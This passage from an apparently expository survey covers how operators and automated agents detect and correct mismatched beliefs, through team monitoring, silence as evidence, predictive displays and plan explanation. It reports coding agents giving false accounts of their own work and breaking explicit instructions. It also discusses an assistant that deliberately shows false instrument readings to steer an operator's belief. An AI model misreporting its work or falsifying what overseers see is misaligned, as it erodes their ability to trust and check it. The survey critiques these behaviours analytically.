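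To test the effect of an unreliable link, the researchers hid a random 10 per cent of the messages from Overseer in three of the runs and lowered the probability it assigned to each predicted message from 1 to 0.9. Without the lower probability, Overseer would have kept waiting for messages it had missed. Accuracy fell by less than 8 per cent in two of the runs and by slightly more than 10 per cent in the third.

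Five novices also worked through the same three runs, with printed copies of the messages, the plan hierarchy and the average length of each step, and as much time as they wanted. They averaged about 60 per cent, which shows that the task was hard for people who understood the plan but had no experience of the team. One expert, the paper's first author, did worse than Overseer in two runs and much better in the third. The expert already knew those runs, so the comparison probably overstates how well human experts would do. One expert and three runs are also too few to establish that Overseer performs at an expert's level.

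### Disagreement that the assumption hides

Assuming that the agents agree makes the estimate more precise, as long as they do. But if one helicopter announces a new step and a teammate never receives the message, Overseer will estimate that both have moved on to that step. Its fast algorithm cannot represent two members of a team working on different joint plans, although Kaminka and colleagues say that extra checks can catch many such cases.

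Two of the researchers, Kaminka and Tambe, had studied this problem earlier in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2000). Their method, socially attentive monitoring, looked for failures in the relationships between agents, such as two teammates following different plans, instead of checking only whether each agent was progressing towards its goal. Such failures made up at least 30 per cent of the failures reported in their battlefield and football simulations.

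In one simulation, two attack helicopters and a scout were flying to a waypoint, where the attackers were supposed to land while the scout flew ahead to look for the enemy. One attacker's sensor failed, so it missed the waypoint and flew on with the scout. None of the software pilots noticed the problem, because each took the lack of any message to the contrary as a sign that all was well. Human observers noticed it quickly because one attacker had landed and the other had not.

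Kaminka and Tambe's method lists the plans that would explain each teammate's visible behavior. A scout flying forward might be scouting, or it might have missed the waypoint and still be flying in formation. The monitor then has to choose among the possible combinations. It can prefer the one with the most agreement or the one with the most disagreement. These are the results when one of the attackers does the monitoring:

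| Who misses the waypoint | Preferring agreement | Preferring disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Correctly silent | False alarm |
| One attacker | Detects the disagreement | Detects the disagreement |
| Both attackers | Misses the disagreement | Detects the disagreement |
| Only the scout | Misses the disagreement | Detects the disagreement |
| All three | Correctly silent | False alarm |

Detection is sound if every alarm reflects a real disagreement, and complete if every disagreement causes an alarm. Kaminka and Tambe proved that a monitor that prefers explanations in which teammates agree is always sound, and one that prefers explanations in which they disagree is always complete. Both proofs require the monitor's list of explanations to include the plan each teammate is actually following. Kaminka and Tambe also proved that no fixed rule based only on the amount of agreement can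 be both sound and complete. When the scout flies forward, the attacker sees the same thing whether or not the two agree, so a fixed rule has to give the same answer in both cases.

A monitor can still run both calculations. When they give the same answer about whether there is a disagreement, that answer is correct. The monitor needs to check only when the answers differ, which happened in four of the eight possible combinations of failures at the waypoint. A check would usually be a new message, but the monitor would need one half as often as with the stricter method alone.

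These methods look for disagreement and not error, which is why silence counts as correct when all three helicopters miss the waypoint.

### When detection can be both sound and complete

The results improve if every team member does the monitoring. Suppose both attackers miss the waypoint. They can't tell that the scout has moved on to the next plan, because it flies forward under both plans. But the scout expects them to land, sees them still flying and detects the disagreement. If only the scout misses the waypoint, it sees the attackers land when it expects them to be flying beside it.

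Kaminka and Tambe proved that this arrangement is sound and complete under certain conditions. For any two plans the team might confuse, at least one member must behave in a visibly different way under each. Every member must watch the members whose behavior differs, include the true plan among the explanations it considers, and prefer explanations in which the team agrees when behavior is ambiguous. Under these conditions, at least one member will notice any disagreement, though not every member will.

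The vehicle at the bridge meets the visibility condition only after the last junction, when its next position report would show which route it had taken. Before the trip, an engineer can check, for every pair of modes and plans, whether any existing report or command would differ between them. The vehicle's hold and late-hold modes fail this test if they share a code.

The requirement for a full list of explanations is harder to meet when one of the parties is human. The helicopters chose from a known set of plans, but an operator may want something the engineers never listed, such as an inspection of the bridge.

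Detecting a disagreement is also easier than explaining it. In another example, the scout knew that the attackers should have joined it and correctly concluded that the team had split, but it wrongly supposed that headquarters had ordered them to halt. The attackers had actually never received its message. When the monitor identifies the plans correctly, it can work back to the beliefs behind them. If one helicopter is flying in formation and another has landed to wait, the monitor can infer that only the second thinks it has reached the waypoint. This one contradictory belief explains the difference between their plans, and a short message could settle it.

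### How much silence proves

Overseer's predicted messages are a special case of a general inference. Suppose the operator and the vehicle agreed at the depot to use a spare mode code as a warning that the bridge is blocked. The vehicle is now close enough to see the bridge. The operator thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the bridge is blocked and a 90 per cent chance that a warning would arrive if it were. The software at the operator's desk moves the vehicle smoothly along the map between reports, so the operator can't tell whether an ordinary report arrived or a report was lost. Ten seconds pass without a warning.

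If the bridge were blocked, this would happen 10 per cent of the time. If it were open, it would always happen. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the bridge is blocked is now

0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 0.024.

The strength of this evidence depends on how reliably a warning would have arrived:

| Chance that a warning would arrive | "Blocked" after one silent report | "Blocked" after three |
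|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.024 | 0.0002 |
| 50 per cent | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Zero, because there is no warning rule | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Without a rule, the vehicle would be silent whether the bridge was open or blocked, so the operator could not infer the bridge's state from silence. The officers on the Royal Majesty treated the position alarm as though it belonged in the first row, when it effectively belonged in the last.

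Repeated silence is also weaker evidence than the last column suggests. The figures for three reports hold only if each warning has an independent chance of getting through. Suppose instead there is a 5 per cent chance that the vehicle's barrier detector has been broken since the start of the trip. No amount of silence can then bring the probability of "blocked" below about 0.012, because a vehicle with a broken detector would never send a warning.

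A lost warning can leave later evidence too weak to change the operator's decision. Suppose the bridge is blocked but the warning goes missing, and the silence lowers the operator's estimated probability of a blockage from 0.2 to 0.024. The vehicle then slows down in a way that is ten times as likely if the bridge is blocked. This raises the estimate only to about 0.2, so the bridge still looks like the better route. An operator who had drawn no conclusion from the silence would have gone from 0.2 to 0.71 and chosen the detour. Both calculations are sensible, and on most trips the operator who draws a conclusion from silence will be closer to the truth. But an operator who overestimates the warning's reliability will be slow to notice that it has failed.

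The desk software can do better than the operator because it detects whether a report arrived. Suppose the vehicle always recognises a blocked bridge, and the 10 per cent consists entirely of lost reports. An ordinary report then proves that the bridge is open. A missing report leaves the probability of a blocked bridge at 0.2, as long as the losses don't depend on the state of the bridge. *Decentralized LQ-Consistent Event-triggered Control over a Shared Contention-based Network* (2019) proves the corresponding result for devices that compete to use the same network. If the chance of a failed transmission doesn't depend on the state of the system, the receiver should carry its earlier estimate forward. An operator who can't tell whether a report arrived is left with 0.024, a weighted average of zero and 0.2.

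### Reporting only when the estimate is wrong

Engineers use silence deliberately in event-triggered estimation, where a sender transmits only when the receiver's estimate has become too inaccurate. In *Event-based State Estimation* (2017), the sensor and the receiver run the same prediction program on the same data, so the sensor can compute the receiver's current prediction without querying it. The sensor sends its measurement only if it differs from that prediction by more than a set limit. A higher limit reduces the number of messages but allows larger errors.

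For example, suppose the desk software predicts that the vehicle is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, and the vehicle reports only when it is more than 100 metres from its predicted position. If the vehicle slows to 40, it falls behind the prediction by about 2.8 metres every second and passes the limit after 36 seconds. If it checks every ten seconds, it skips three reports and sends the fourth. From each skipped report, the receiver can infer that the vehicle was within 100 metres of its predicted position at that check.

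Many receivers ignore this information. *Predictive and Self Triggering for Event-based State Estimation* (2016) calls it "negative information" and leaves it out to keep the program simple. In principle it is easy to include. *Distributed Event-based State Estimation* (2015) explains that a Bayesian receiver updates on a range of possible measurements instead of a single one. *Exploration into Optimal State Estimation with Event-triggered Communication* (2023) proves that an estimate based on the whole run of silences is, on average, at least as precise as one based on only the latest. In the example, the latest silence shows that the vehicle is now roughly where it should be, but only the earlier ones rule out that it stopped for a minute and then made up the time.

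The time a message arrives also carries information. According to *The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (2016), if there is no delay and both sides have perfect clocks, the time of a transmission reveals the size of the error, and the sender needs to add only one bit for its direction. The vehicle would only have to report whether it was 100 metres ahead of the prediction or behind it. Delay reduces this benefit, because the receiver no longer knows exactly when the vehicle passed the limit.

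Silence is harder to interpret when messages can be lost. Xu, Mo and Xie (2018), in *Remote State Estimation with Stochastic Event-triggered Sensor Schedule*, studied a receiver that has the link's failure rate but can't distinguish a lost message from one the sensor didn't send. Silence means the measurement was probably close to the expected value if the sensor sent nothing, but it gives no information about the measurement if the message was lost. The best estimate is an average over every possible history of losses, weighted by probability. The number of histories doubles at each step and passes a thousand after ten steps, so Xu and colleagues also developed approximations that need less computation.

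A lost correction also leaves the sender wrong about the receiver, because the vehicle's software assumes that the desk has the new position. The two programs then make different predictions, and the desk misreads the vehicle's silence. Acknowledgements help, but on an unreliable link they can never make the correction common knowledge.

Event-triggered reporting also leaves the operator unable to tell a vehicle with a dead transmitter from one that is exactly on schedule, because both are silent. Regular reports carry a lot of predictable information, but their arrival shows that the link is working. The vehicle at the bridge already has a slot every ten seconds, so it would gain little by leaving slots empty. It would do better to keep sending regular reports and use the spare codes for exceptions.

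### Mismatches in logs and conversations

Operators and language-model agents exchange far more text than the vehicle's reports of its position and mode, and researchers have begun to search that text for mismatched beliefs. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, programs that edit files and run commands on a developer's behalf. The developers' tools had already logged the sessions. A language model identified places where a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and a second pass discarded almost half of these for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93 per cent to be genuine.

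In 38 per cent of the episodes the agent broke an explicit instruction, and in 27 per cent it misread what the developer wanted. In 23 per cent it gave a false account of its own work, for example by saying that a feature was finished when it did not run. An episode could belong to more than one category. Mismatches became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but false accounts made up a growing share of them.

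Overseer treats a message that a plan has ended as certain proof that it has. With a coding agent, "done" is only evidence, and an operator should weigh it according to how often the agent is wrong. The log often contains better evidence, such as test results and error messages, which software could compare with the agent's claims without asking the agent anything.

Tang and colleagues could find only the mismatches that developers mentioned in the conversation, so they missed any that a developer quietly fixed in the code. The absence of further complaints also doesn't show that a problem was solved. The logs showed a resolution in only 9 per cent of the episodes, and in 91 per cent of those the agent corrected itself only after the developer objected.

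A request can also reveal a mistaken belief before anyone objects. *BASIS* (2026) tests whether an agent notices that a user's request rests on a false assumption. In one example, a user is wrong about which Python environment is causing an error. Doing exactly what the user asks would leave the error in place, so the agent has to infer the mistaken belief from the request, a form of inverse planning, and switch to the right environment. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) has a language model sort the differences in how two speakers understand a situation into types such as contradictions and false beliefs.

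Some disagreements leave no trace in the conversation. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a manager who tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging a client's code. The manager means an old system written in the language Lua, but the engineer agrees and spends a week studying PyTorch, its modern successor.

To measure how well software can find such cases, Liu and colleagues generated conversations with disagreements planted in them. They scored each model on F1, which combines the share of its reported disagreements that were real with the share of planted ones it found. When nine language models read the transcript and listed the disagreements, the best scored 34 per cent. When the models instead wrote multiple-choice questions for simulated participants to answer separately, the best score rose to 49.5 per cent. A small model trained for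 the task reached 51.8 per cent, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the best of the nine.

Newer models may read transcripts better, but the main obstacle seems to be missing information rather than reasoning. When the researchers gave three of the models each participant's private goals and assumptions, which were not in the transcripts, scores rose to between 76 and 84 per cent, and the weakest model almost caught up with the others.

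The trained model's questions also worked with people. In 18 real meetings, they uncovered an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed they had not voiced, though nobody knows how many they missed. Each question adds a message, so on a link with no spare capacity the method is usable only before or after the task. For example, an operator and a vehicle's planning software could answer the same questions about a route before the vehicle leaves the depot, when a difference in their answers would still be easy to resolve.

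Software that finds gaps between people's beliefs can also help someone exploit those gaps. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which infers from a conversation what each speaker thinks the other believes, raises this risk about its own method. Liu and colleagues advise against letting an employer analyse conversations without the participants' knowledge or use the results to judge their performance. Operators who suspected this was happening might write less in their messages, giving the software less to analyse.

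## Changing what the operator's existing display shows

Software that has estimated an operator's beliefs can try to correct a mistaken one by changing what the operator's existing screen shows, without enlarging the screen or sending more data over the link. The software might pick a more useful fact to display, or draw the vehicle where it probably is now instead of at its last reported position. It might also move an instrument's needle away from the true reading because the operator tends to misread it.

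### Choosing a display for the belief it produces

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, developed a general method called assistive state estimation. An assistant program estimates the state of the world and predicts what the operator would believe after seeing each possible display. It then shows the display that brings the predicted belief closest to its own:

õₜ = arg min D( b(sₜ) ‖ b_H(sₜ | õ) ), over all possible displays õ

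Here sₜ is the state at time t, b is the assistant's belief, and b_H is the assistant's prediction of the operator's belief after seeing display õ and everything shown before it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from b to b_H. The assistant doesn't need to know the operator's current goal, because it only tries to make the operator's belief accurate and leaves the choice of action to the operator.

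In the bridge example, suppose engineers have given the three spare mode codes the meanings "slow traffic", "stationary traffic" and "bridge blocked". The vehicle's probability for "open" is 0.1, and its software predicts how the operator would respond to each report:

| Report | Operator's predicted probability of "open" | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mode report | 0.80 | 1.65 bits |
| Slow traffic | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
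| Stationary traffic | 0.25 | 0.10 bits |
| Bridge blocked | 0.01 | 0.21 bits |

The vehicle sends "stationary traffic". "Bridge blocked" scores worse because it would make the operator more certain than the vehicle is.

These predictions require a model of how the operator interprets a display. The assistant learns one much as the same three researchers' 2018 software learned Lunar Lander players' beliefs about how the craft moves. It records a person's actions on several tasks, asks afterwards what the goal of each task was, and uses inverse planning to find the model of perception that makes the actions most probable. If θ stands for the settings of the model, the probability of an action a is

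P(a | θ) = ∫ π(a | s) b_θ(s) ds

where π(a | s) is the chance that a competent person would take that action in state s, and b_θ(s) is how probable the person thinks that state is. For example, someone who keeps correcting a tilt too late is acting sensibly if they think the tilt is smaller than it is.

The method attributes every systematic mistake to perception. But a player could also correct a tilt too late because of slow reactions or a false belief about how the craft moves. An assistant that can represent only misjudged tilt will infer it in all these cases, and may correct an error the player isn't making.

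### Four tasks with twelve people

Twelve people each tried the assistant on four tasks. For the first two tasks in the table, the researchers supplied the model of perception, and for the other two the assistant had to learn it. The F statistic compares the difference between two conditions with the remaining variation. With 12 participants, a value of F(1,11) above about 4.8 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but F doesn't measure the size of the improvement.

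| Task | What the assistant changed | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits | Order in which rows of pixels appeared | Random order | 74.2 against 71.7 per cent correct |
| Driving with delayed video | Old images, replaced by predicted ones | Images as they arrived | F(1,11) = 41.01 |
| Navigating with an incomplete map | Which nearby object the text named | Text without assistance | F(1,11) = 18.02 |
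| Keeping a lander level | Angle of the tilt indicator | True angle | F(1,11) = 6.30 |

In the digit task, the screen revealed a handwritten digit one row of pixels at a time. The assistant could see the whole image and tended to start with inky rows near the middle. The paper's text calls the 71.7 per cent result "unassisted", but its unassisted condition revealed the rows from top to bottom, and the statistical test used the random order. The assistant did much better than the top-to-bottom order but only slightly better than the random order.

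In the driving game, the video alternated between showing live images for a quarter of a second and freezing on the last one for a quarter of a second. Participants could tell that the picture was late but steered as if it were current. The assistant received the same images, predicted the present view from the last live image and the participant's recent steering, and displayed its prediction. Participants then stayed on the road much better but were less aware of the delay. Their average agreement that they could tell the picture was sometimes late fell from 6.83 to 4.25 on a seven-point scale. The incoming images were as late as before, so participants would have had less warning that the picture might be wrong.

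In the navigation task, participants moved around a grid of 25 squares without seeing their own position. At each step, a line of text named one object in front of them, and the screen marked where their map showed that object. The researchers had left some objects off the map, and others appeared on it in several places. The assistant learned from earlier attempts that people ignored the missing objects, so it named only objects that appeared on the map exactly once. A simpler assistant assumed that participants knew every object, and they rated it no more helpful than the unassisted text.

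In the lander game, the researchers made the craft hard to see and used a line to show its tilt. Participants acted as though the tilt were smaller than the line showed. The assistant therefore rotated the line further from level, by a different amount for each person, and participants kept the craft more level.

Practice may explain part of the improvement in the last two tasks. The assistant had to learn from unassisted attempts, so every participant used the trained navigation assistant last and played the lander game unassisted first. Reddy and colleagues point out that performance was fairly constant without the assistant and improved sharply once participants had it. Practice is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. A comparison group that continued without assistance would have been a better check, especially for the lander game, where the evidence is weakest.

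The researchers also acknowledge that they don't know whether participants' beliefs became more accurate. A player who judged the tilt perfectly but reacted too gently might also do better with an exaggerated line. In a separate simulation, which recorded the simulated users' beliefs, the assistant raised the probability that a user typically assigned to their true position from about 18 to 49 per cent. But the assistant had an exact model of the simulated user, which no one has for a real operator.

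### An instrument that is wrong on purpose

The lander assistant had access to the lander's true tilt but displayed a false angle. Reddy and colleagues describe their approach as a way to "trick" people into the correct estimate. For example, a player who reads every angle as half its size would need to see a line at 10 degrees to correctly estimate a 5-degree tilt.

The assistant may be wrong about the state too. Reddy and colleagues answer that it only has to be more accurate than the user. Their simulation of the driving game partly supports this. As they lengthened the delay, the assistant's predictions got worse, but the simulated driver still did better with the predictions than without them.

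Their answer works less well when the operator has information the assistant lacks. If the operator's map and the vehicle's traffic evidence are independent, both parties should give "open" a probability of about 0.31. A display chosen to move the operator's estimate to the vehicle's 0.1 would in effect discard the map's evidence. An operator who sees only the assistant's version also has nothing to check it against, much like the officers on the Royal Majesty.

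Operators may also adapt to the assistance, though the method assumes that they keep reading the display the same way. Reddy and colleagues say that adaptation tends to improve performance in practice, but their participants played the lander game with assistance only ten times, for about ten seconds each time. Suppose that after a few weeks a player realises that the line doubles the tilt and starts to halve it deliberately, on top of their old habit of reading angles as half their size. A 5-degree tilt appears as 10 degrees, and the player now reads it as 2.5. If the assistant retrains on the late corrections that follow, it will show the tilt at four times its true size, and the player may start to compensate for that as well. On an ordinary instrument, the same player would now read 5 degrees as 1.25, which is worse than before the assistance began.

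Reddy and colleagues do not discuss what happens when a second person reads the instrument. Because the assistant fits the exaggeration to one player, an instructor who reads angles accurately would think the craft was tilted 10 degrees and might take over without good reason. An investigator replaying the screen after an accident would make the same mistake unless the software had also recorded the true angle.

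Messages in words have the same problem. Suppose the operator at the bridge discounts "stationary traffic" because cars often queue there, and the report would lower their probability of "open" only to 0.7. The divergence after "stationary traffic" would then be 1.15 bits, and "bridge blocked" would become the best choice, with a divergence of 0.21 bits. The vehicle would then report as fact something to which it assigns a probability of 0.9. The operator might end up with a reasonable belief, but a colleague who took the report literally might tell the police that the bridge was closed.

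In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) proved that an assistant working for a human's benefit must sometimes interfere with what the human observes to act optimally. This can be true even when the human also acts optimally and the assistant could take an otherwise equivalent action that doesn't interfere. Engineers who want a rule against false readings therefore have to impose it separately and accept that it will sometimes reduce performance.

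Assistive state estimation can work under such a rule if engineers allow only true displays, as in the digit and navigation tasks. *MIRROR* (2022) has a similar aim for a driver who can't see every nearby car. A robot with more sensor readings chooses what to reveal, by speech or on a head-up display, based on what the driver already believes and can see.

Another safeguard is to tell operators how the display is altered. IISE's *Z94.9 Human Factors (Ergonomics) Engineering*, a glossary for industrial engineers, defines an older technique called quickening, in which the displayed error combines the present error with its velocity and acceleration. The display then shows where the system is heading if nobody acts. Quickening also shows something other than the present reading, but it uses the same formula for everyone, so training can cover it. In *Pseudo-Quickening*, Gill, Wickens and colleagues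 (1982) used the brightness of a cursor to show when to switch the control input. They found that both quickening and pseudo-quickening had some advantages over a conventional display. A brightness cue can advise the operator without moving the cursor from its true position.

### Showing where the vehicle is now

A predictive display shows an estimate of the present state to an operator who would otherwise see only old data. It corrects for delay, which affects everyone who looks at the screen, so the display doesn't need to be tailored to one operator's errors.

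Suppose the vehicle is moving towards the barrier at 2 metres a second. Just before the next report arrives, it may be 20 metres beyond the position on the operator's screen. Software at the desk can move the marker forward by 2 metres every second without using the link, but a single sharp marker at 20 metres would give the operator false confidence. If the true speed could be half a metre a second higher or lower, the marker should cover 15 to 25 metres beyond the last report when the next report is due. If the vehicle might have stopped immediately after reporting, the range should start at zero.

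Designers can keep the original data visible beside the prediction. *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021) adds the vehicle's predicted position to the delayed camera image. *Predictive Wand* (2023) draws an arrow from the current state to the state it predicts after the delay. When the next report arrives, the operator can see how far off the prediction was and learn how much to trust it, which the driving assistant that replaced the whole image did not allow.

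Predictions can fail when the operator most needs them. According to *SRPT vs Smith Predictor for Vehicle Teleoperation* (2023), displays that predict from a model of the vehicle become less accurate on slippery roads or in a crosswind. Displays that extrapolate from the vehicle's recent movements don't need a model, but they take time to become accurate. Combining the two approaches helps only a little.

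### Delay and prediction in recent experiments

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten people steer a simulated robot by joystick with delays of up to half a second. Speed and accuracy first dropped significantly at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain activity changed at a lower delay, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in a way that suggests greater mental effort. With only ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small loss of performance at delays below 200 milliseconds.

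*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) found a sharper limit in 180 simulated drives. Lane keeping was robust up to a one-way video delay of 150 milliseconds and collapsed between 150 and 225 milliseconds. The driver was an automatic controller, so a person's limit may differ. Waymo's median delay to its centres abroad is above that range, but its agents do not steer the cars.

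Operators who misjudge a delayed robot's position overshoot, wait for the video to catch up and then correct in the opposite direction, according to *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026). The paper recommends reducing the largest sources of delay, such as filtering, the robot's own motion and the video, instead of focusing on faster algorithms. If engineers can remove a delay this way, the display has less to predict.

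*RoboTwin* (Yelchuri, Singh and colleagues, 2025) replaces delayed video with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot and its surroundings that runs on the operator's computer. A second copy runs beside the robot, where software compares a camera image with the simulated scene and sends back only the differences, much as in event-triggered reporting.

Seventeen people who traced a spiral with a robot arm reported a lower workload with the twin than with video. With a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, the example drawings made with the twin were also steadier, though Yelchuri and colleagues give no measurements of tracing error. They say showing known objects took 25 times less bandwidth, but their figures of 17,500 packets of 1,500 bytes against 600 packets of 46 bytes imply a saving of about 950 times in total data.

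The twin can also hide the fact that the camera's view is blocked. If the robot's arm comes between the single camera and a tool, the software can't detect the tool and may leave it out of the operator's scene. Video would at least show the operator that the arm was in the way.

Two other systems use a local image to make delay less noticeable. In *Visual-Haptic Model Mediated Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025), 15 people performed remote scans, and a preview image reduced both completion time and mental demand. With the preview, a delay of 500 milliseconds made no significant difference to time or effort. The study concludes that the preview fully compensated for the delay's effect on effort, but a sample this small could have missed a modest difference. *Vision in Action* (2025) builds a three-dimensional scene from a robot's camera and renders the operator's view from it in under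 7 milliseconds, while the robot's head follows more slowly. The operator can look around immediately but sees only surfaces the camera has already captured.

Video-generating AI models could in principle predict a whole street scene. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*, gave five publicly available models recent images from a driving simulator and had them generate the next eight, about half a second of video. No model was accurate, stable and fast enough. They took 1.3 to 3.9 seconds per image, about 20 to 60 times too long, and the most accurate model took 25 seconds to generate all eight images.

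At low resolution, the fastest model drifted towards a generic scene unrelated to the actual street. An operator might notice a frozen image, but could mistake a plausible invented road for the real one. Khalil and Kwon didn't adapt the models to driving, so models trained for driving may do much better. They also didn't test the models with operators or compare them with leaving the last real image on the screen, a baseline that any predictive display should beat.

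### Sending only what the task needs

Designers can also make better use of a display by leaving out whatever doesn't affect the operator's decision. *Pragmatic Image Compression for Human-in-the-Loop Decision-Making* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2021) compresses an image so that a person will take the same action they would have taken on seeing the original. During training, people see either the original or a compressed version at random, and a program is trained to predict from their actions which one they saw. The compressor is trained to make this prediction as hard as possible.

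In tests with still images, the method needed up to two to four times fewer bits than the comparison methods. Twelve people also played a driving game in which each image could use only 85 bits, half of what the full set of features required. The compressor preserved nearby bends and discarded the road farther ahead. Participants drove much farther along the road than when the software chose features at random (F(1,11) = 176.32), and did about as well as with uncompressed images.

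The compressor replaces the details it leaves out with plausible random ones. For people judging the price of a car, it kept the car's general shape and randomized the paint. For people judging whether a car was dark or light, it kept the color and changed details that affected the apparent price. A colleague who checked the car's color on a screen meant for judging price could see a realistic but wrong color. A blurred or gray patch would use no more bandwidth and would show that the information was missing.

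The information an operator needs can also change during a trip. If the operator at the bridge trusts the vehicle's estimate, one bit is enough to show whether the probability of "open" is above 0.625, and so which route is better. If the detour then becomes faster, the threshold rises. An operator who knows only that the probability is above 0.625 can no longer tell which route is better, but one who received the probability itself still can.

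*Semantically-Aware ISR*, an August 2026 call for proposals from DARPA, the American defence research agency, seeks a system of this kind for small surveillance drones. The system should cut video data by at least 90 per cent while keeping at least 85 per cent of the video's usefulness for the task. It should ultimately work over links as slow as 1 kilobit a second, which carry 1,250 bytes in ten seconds. These are targets for an 18-month project.

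Operators would describe what they need in ordinary language, such as whether the pattern of people entering a building has changed in the past 20 minutes. They could also revise the request during the flight. The tests will include at least one scenario withheld from the developers, which should show whether the system can handle a task it wasn't built around.

DARPA also requires that operators be able to check why the system transmitted, suppressed or summarised information, and that each transmission include a confidence level and a reason. These explanations use some of the capacity the compression saves. They can't show an operator what was in a part of the image that the drone wrongly left out as irrelevant. If the drone stored its original video until landing, people could check those omissions afterwards without using the link.

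## Explaining only the differences that matter

An explanation in words, like a compressed image, can leave out whatever would not change the operator's decision. Suppose a newer link to the vehicle at the bridge has room for a line of text in every command and report. The vehicle is about to take the detour, but the operator expects it to cross the bridge. The vehicle's information may differ from the operator's on dozens of facts, most of them irrelevant to the route, so the line should give the one that makes the detour look sensible.

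### Model reconciliation

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) turned this choice into a search problem. A planning model lists the starting state, the goal, and what each available action requires, changes and costs. The robot has its own model, Mᴿ, and an estimate, Mᴴ, of the model the operator uses to judge its plans. It chooses the plan π with the lowest cost in Mᴿ. The operator will find π puzzling if Mᴴ allows a lower-cost plan or if π would not work in Mᴴ.

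Model reconciliation corrects parts of Mᴴ, always towards Mᴿ, until

C(π, M̂) = C*(M̂)

where M̂ is the corrected model, C(π, M̂) is what the robot's plan costs in it, and C*(M̂) is the cost of the cheapest plan in it. The program tries single corrections first, then pairs and so on, so the first set that works is also the smallest.

The paper's example is a mobile robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, because it may otherwise topple over. To carry a block to another place, it plans four actions: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put the block down. It can also lower its torso as a separate action. The operator's model lacks three facts:

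- A: The robot can move only with its arm tucked.
- B: The robot can move only with its torso lowered.
- C: Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The operator therefore expects three actions and sees no reason to tuck the arm. With so few differences, it is possible to check every explanation by hand:

| Corrections sent | Operator's cheapest plan | Does the robot's plan make sense? |
|---|---|---|
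| None | 3 actions | No, tucking the arm looks needless |
| A | 4 actions | Yes |
| B | 4 actions | No, the torso still seems to be up |
| C | 3 actions | No, tucking the arm looks needless |
| A and B | 5 actions | No, the torso still seems to be up |
| A and C | 4 actions | Yes |
| B and C | 4 actions | Yes |
| A, B and C | 4 actions | Yes |

The smallest explanation is A, but it stops working if the operator later learns B, perhaps from the manual, because the plan then seems to skip a step. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if it still works whatever else the operator learns. The smallest monotonic explanations here have two corrections, either A and C or B and C.

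The paper gives B and C, but A and C together seem more helpful. An operator who knows only B and C can tell that the robot's plan is as short as possible, but not why it tucks the arm, because they can find an equally short plan that lowers the torso without tucking it. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users value theoretically equivalent explanations differently.

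At the bridge, suppose the vehicle's software estimates 9 minutes for the detour instead of 10, and 5 minutes for the open bridge instead of 4. An operator who learned both figures but still gave "open" a probability of 0.8 would expect the bridge to take 8 minutes and would still choose it. Learning about the stationary traffic would lower that probability to about 0.31 and raise the bridge's expected time to about 15 minutes. The line of text therefore needs to mention only the traffic.

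In computer tests where the two models differed in ten ways, the program needed only one to three corrections. In a set of delivery problems with five differences, it needed four or five corrections. Searching was slow. In one type of problem, it took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

The test for an optimal plan may also be too demanding. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans, noting that optimal planning is undecidable for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete modes, such as vehicles. This means no program can solve every case.

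### Tests with people

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), an empirical study with the same main title as the original paper, tested the method on people in a mock search and rescue. In one experiment, 22 students played a robot with an accurate map of a damaged building. They had to justify 12 routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking corrections on it. The 12 students who weren't told to be brief mostly marked every difference, while the 10 who had to use as little information as possible mostly produced minimal explanations.

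In another experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of the robot's routes was the best available or only workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for explanations were right in the great majority of cases. But when the route was already the best one on their own map, people still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The scoring rewarded caution and comparing routes is hard, so an operator may want an explanation even when there is no mismatch.

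The robot can also avoid explaining by choosing a plan that the operator already expects. In this experiment, plans that made sense on the commander's map needed no corrections but had an average plan cost of 16 units. The robot's best plans averaged 5.5 units and needed 2.5 corrections, while compromise plans averaged 8.5 units and needed one.

Some corrections become unnecessary once the operator has watched the robot act. If the robot drives down a corridor that the operator's map shows as blocked, the operator can correct the map without a message. The vehicle's position reports could likewise show the operator that a road they thought was closed is open.

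In these experiments the robot's map was always the accurate one, so the results show that people can follow corrections to their model, but not whether they would notice a wrong correction.

### When the operator's model is unknown

The calculation depends on Mᴴ, which the robot can't observe. The robot can instead choose an explanation that works for every model the operator might plausibly have, which *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* calls a conformant explanation. If Fetch can't tell whether its operator already knows B, explaining only A is risky, but explaining both A and C works either way. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) trains a stand-in for the user's model in advance and uses it to predict the effect of each explanation.

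In *On Model Reconciliation* (Dung and Son, 2022), the robot discovers the relevant differences through dialogue. In their example, block a sits on block b, and the goal is to put b on a. The human's model omits three requirements.

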